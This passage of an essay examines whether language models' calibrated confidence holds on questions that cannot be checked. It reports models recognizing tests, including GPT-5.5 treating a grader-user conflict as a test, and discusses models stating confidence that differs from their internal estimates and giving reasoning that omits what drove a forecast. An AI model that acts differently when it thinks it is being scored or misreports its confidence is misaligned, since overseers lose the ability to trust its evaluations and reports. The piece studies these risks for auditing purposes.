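Models get far more practice than people. The Adelaide students got feedback on 30 questions, whereas Chandak and colleagues trained their model on about 52,000. A developer can also train a model on questions from hundreds of fields and include a reminder in every prompt to apply that training. If people fail to transfer calibration mainly because they don't notice that their training applies, models may largely avoid the problem.

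But with so much practice, a model can also learn to recognize scored questions, which often have a short answer, a closing date and a fixed format for the probability. A developer can copy the format for an uncheckable question, but the model may still recognize it as uncheckable from its content. For example, a question about people's regrets in 200 years can't have an answer key. Højmark and colleagues show selected cases in which models recognized an experiment as a test. In one, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's preferences and a user's as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

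The Canadian analysts may likewise have answered more cautiously because they knew they were being tested, but they took only a handful of tests. Reinforcement learning can score a model on many thousands of attempts and can strengthen any difference in behaviour that raises the score.

Copies of one model are also more likely than human experts to share mistakes, because they learned from the same data. Agreement among ten copies is therefore much weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among ten experts with different training. The experts will make partly different errors, so a client can take their disagreement as a sign that the question is hard.

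### Calibration without honesty

Calibration is measured across many reports, so a model can be perfectly calibrated even if no single report is honest. Suppose a model's internal state distinguishes answers that have a 95% chance of being right from an equal number that have a 65% chance. If the model reports 80% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but each report is 15 points away from its own estimate. A model can also report its estimates faithfully and be badly calibrated because the estimates are wrong.

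An average can also hide a few serious misstatements. If a model's internal estimate is 30% for 1% of all questions but it reports 95% for them, and it reports its estimates accurately for the rest, its average reported confidence is only 0.65 percentage points too high. That 1% could include all the questions about whether the model itself is safe.

Sarfati and colleagues compared Eternis-Forecaster 8B's stated confidence with its internal activity. They trained a probe to predict from this activity whether each forecast would turn out right. Stated confidence ranked the forecasts about as well as the probe did, with an AUC of about 0.76 for both, but it was too high at the upper end. Forecasts given 93% confidence came true 70% of the time, and those given 75% came true 44% of the time. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for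 stated confidence.

Even if a probe is better calibrated than the model, that doesn't show what the model believes or prove that the model was dishonest. The researchers trained the probe on known outcomes, so it could pick up anything in the model's activity that predicts success, including information the model never uses when it produces its probability.

The model's written reasoning was also an incomplete guide to its forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the prompt. The stated probability changed by more than 5 points in 460 cases, but in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between attempts. The reasoning was more complete when the researchers inserted articles they had made up. The model used the false information and cited the article on 81% of questions, and used it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. Across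 both experiments, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases.

A persuasive explanation may add little evidence that a model's stated probability is right. This matters because people who can't check an answer may judge it by the reasoning. When a larger model from the same family had to answer without reasoning, it stated nearly the same confidence as it did with reasoning (a rank correlation of .90) and gave its usual answer on 67% of questions. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the reasoning mostly confirms and sharpens a forecast the model has already reached.

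Probes may not solve the problem of unreliable reports, because researchers need known answers to train them. On a set of questions based on Al Jazeera's reporting, which differed in themes and format from the training questions, the probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.140. Stated confidence did worse, with an ECE of 0.178 and an AUC of only 0.587. Even these questions were about news events with known outcomes, which made them much closer to the training questions than a question about the next century would be.

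### Partial tests

Researchers can't observe calibration on uncheckable questions, but they can look for particular reasons why it might fail.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Leave whole fields out of the training | Calibration that depends on the subject | Anything that all checkable fields have in common |
| Train on easy questions and test on hard ones | Confidence that falls too little | Questions harder than any with a known answer |
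| Wait for outcomes | Any kind of calibration error on forecasts that come due | Questions that never come due |
| Check logical consistency | Contradictions, even on uncheckable questions | Probabilities that fit together but are wrong |

When researchers hold whole fields out of training to test whether calibration transfers, the number of fields matters more than the number of questions. Suppose a model stays calibrated in all ten held-out fields. A model that fails in 26% of such fields would still pass all ten about 5% of the time, so the result can't rule out failure in about a quarter of similar fields, even if each test had thousands of questions.

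Sarfati and colleagues came close to training on easy questions and testing on hard ones when they trained probes on about 4,000 standard mathematics problems and tested them on American competitions, including the AIME, an invitational exam for strong students. For Qwen3-8B without calibration training, the probe had an AUC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.083. On a version of the model they trained to be calibrated, the probe discriminated better, with an AUC of 0.929, but its ECE was 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.125 from the model's stated confidence after a statistical correction. A probe could therefore help in choosing which hard answers to review, even if its probabilities needed correcting.

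Such an experiment is more informative if its questions span several levels of difficulty. If overconfidence grew by 3 points for each 10-point fall in accuracy, for example, researchers could estimate how large it would be on harder questions. They would still have to assume that the trend continues and guess how accurate the model is on questions nobody can answer.

Waiting to see whether forecasts come true is the most direct test. It can expose a model that is calibrated only on questions that seem likely to be scored, provided that nothing in the questions indicates which forecasts people will check later. But if the wait is five years, developers would get results for a model that few people still used. Those results could still help them judge a training method if several generations of models trained in the same way had all remained calibrated.

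Consistency checks can reveal errors in forecasts before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models groups of logically related questions and calculated how much a trader could earn from contradictions in the answers. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. Those probabilities imply a fair price of 60 cents for a bet on each party that pays $1 if the party wins. A trader who sells both bets at that price collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so at least one of the probabilities must be too high.

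Paleka and colleagues found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, but a model can be consistent and wrong. Suppose a model assumes that a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, and so forecasts a 40% chance over 10 years and 64% over 20. These forecasts are consistent with each other, but if the true annual risk is 1%, the right answers are 10% and 18%. The model in the opening example could also pass a simple consistency check by giving 80% to each of its answers and 20% to the opposite, while being right only 60% of the time.

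### The disagreement over relying on transfer

Chandak and colleagues interpret their model's gains on science and factual questions as evidence that calibration learned from forecasting generalizes. Sarfati and colleagues regard probes as a practical tool for calibrating and auditing reasoning models more broadly. These results support using such methods on questions close to the tested ones, especially if a user can score a small sample first.

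Højmark and colleagues are much more sceptical, arguing that a high score on an alignment evaluation may not distinguish a reliably aligned model from one that will behave badly without oversight. The same argument applies to a calibration score if the model has learned to predict its scorer. Kadane and Lichtenstein had a different reason for doubt, which applies even to a judge with no interest in the score.

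The sceptics have shown that calibration on checkable questions can coexist with serious errors elsewhere, but not how often this happens. Researchers could investigate this by collecting questions that look uncheckable but have secret answers, such as the results of unpublished experiments. These would resemble the seed questions that analysts give to human experts, except that the model should have no reason to expect a score. They could then compare the model's calibration on these questions with its calibration on openly scored ones of equal difficulty. A large gap would suggest that the model responds to being scored. A small gap would make that less likely, though the model could still be making the same mistake on every question without a known answer, even a secret one.
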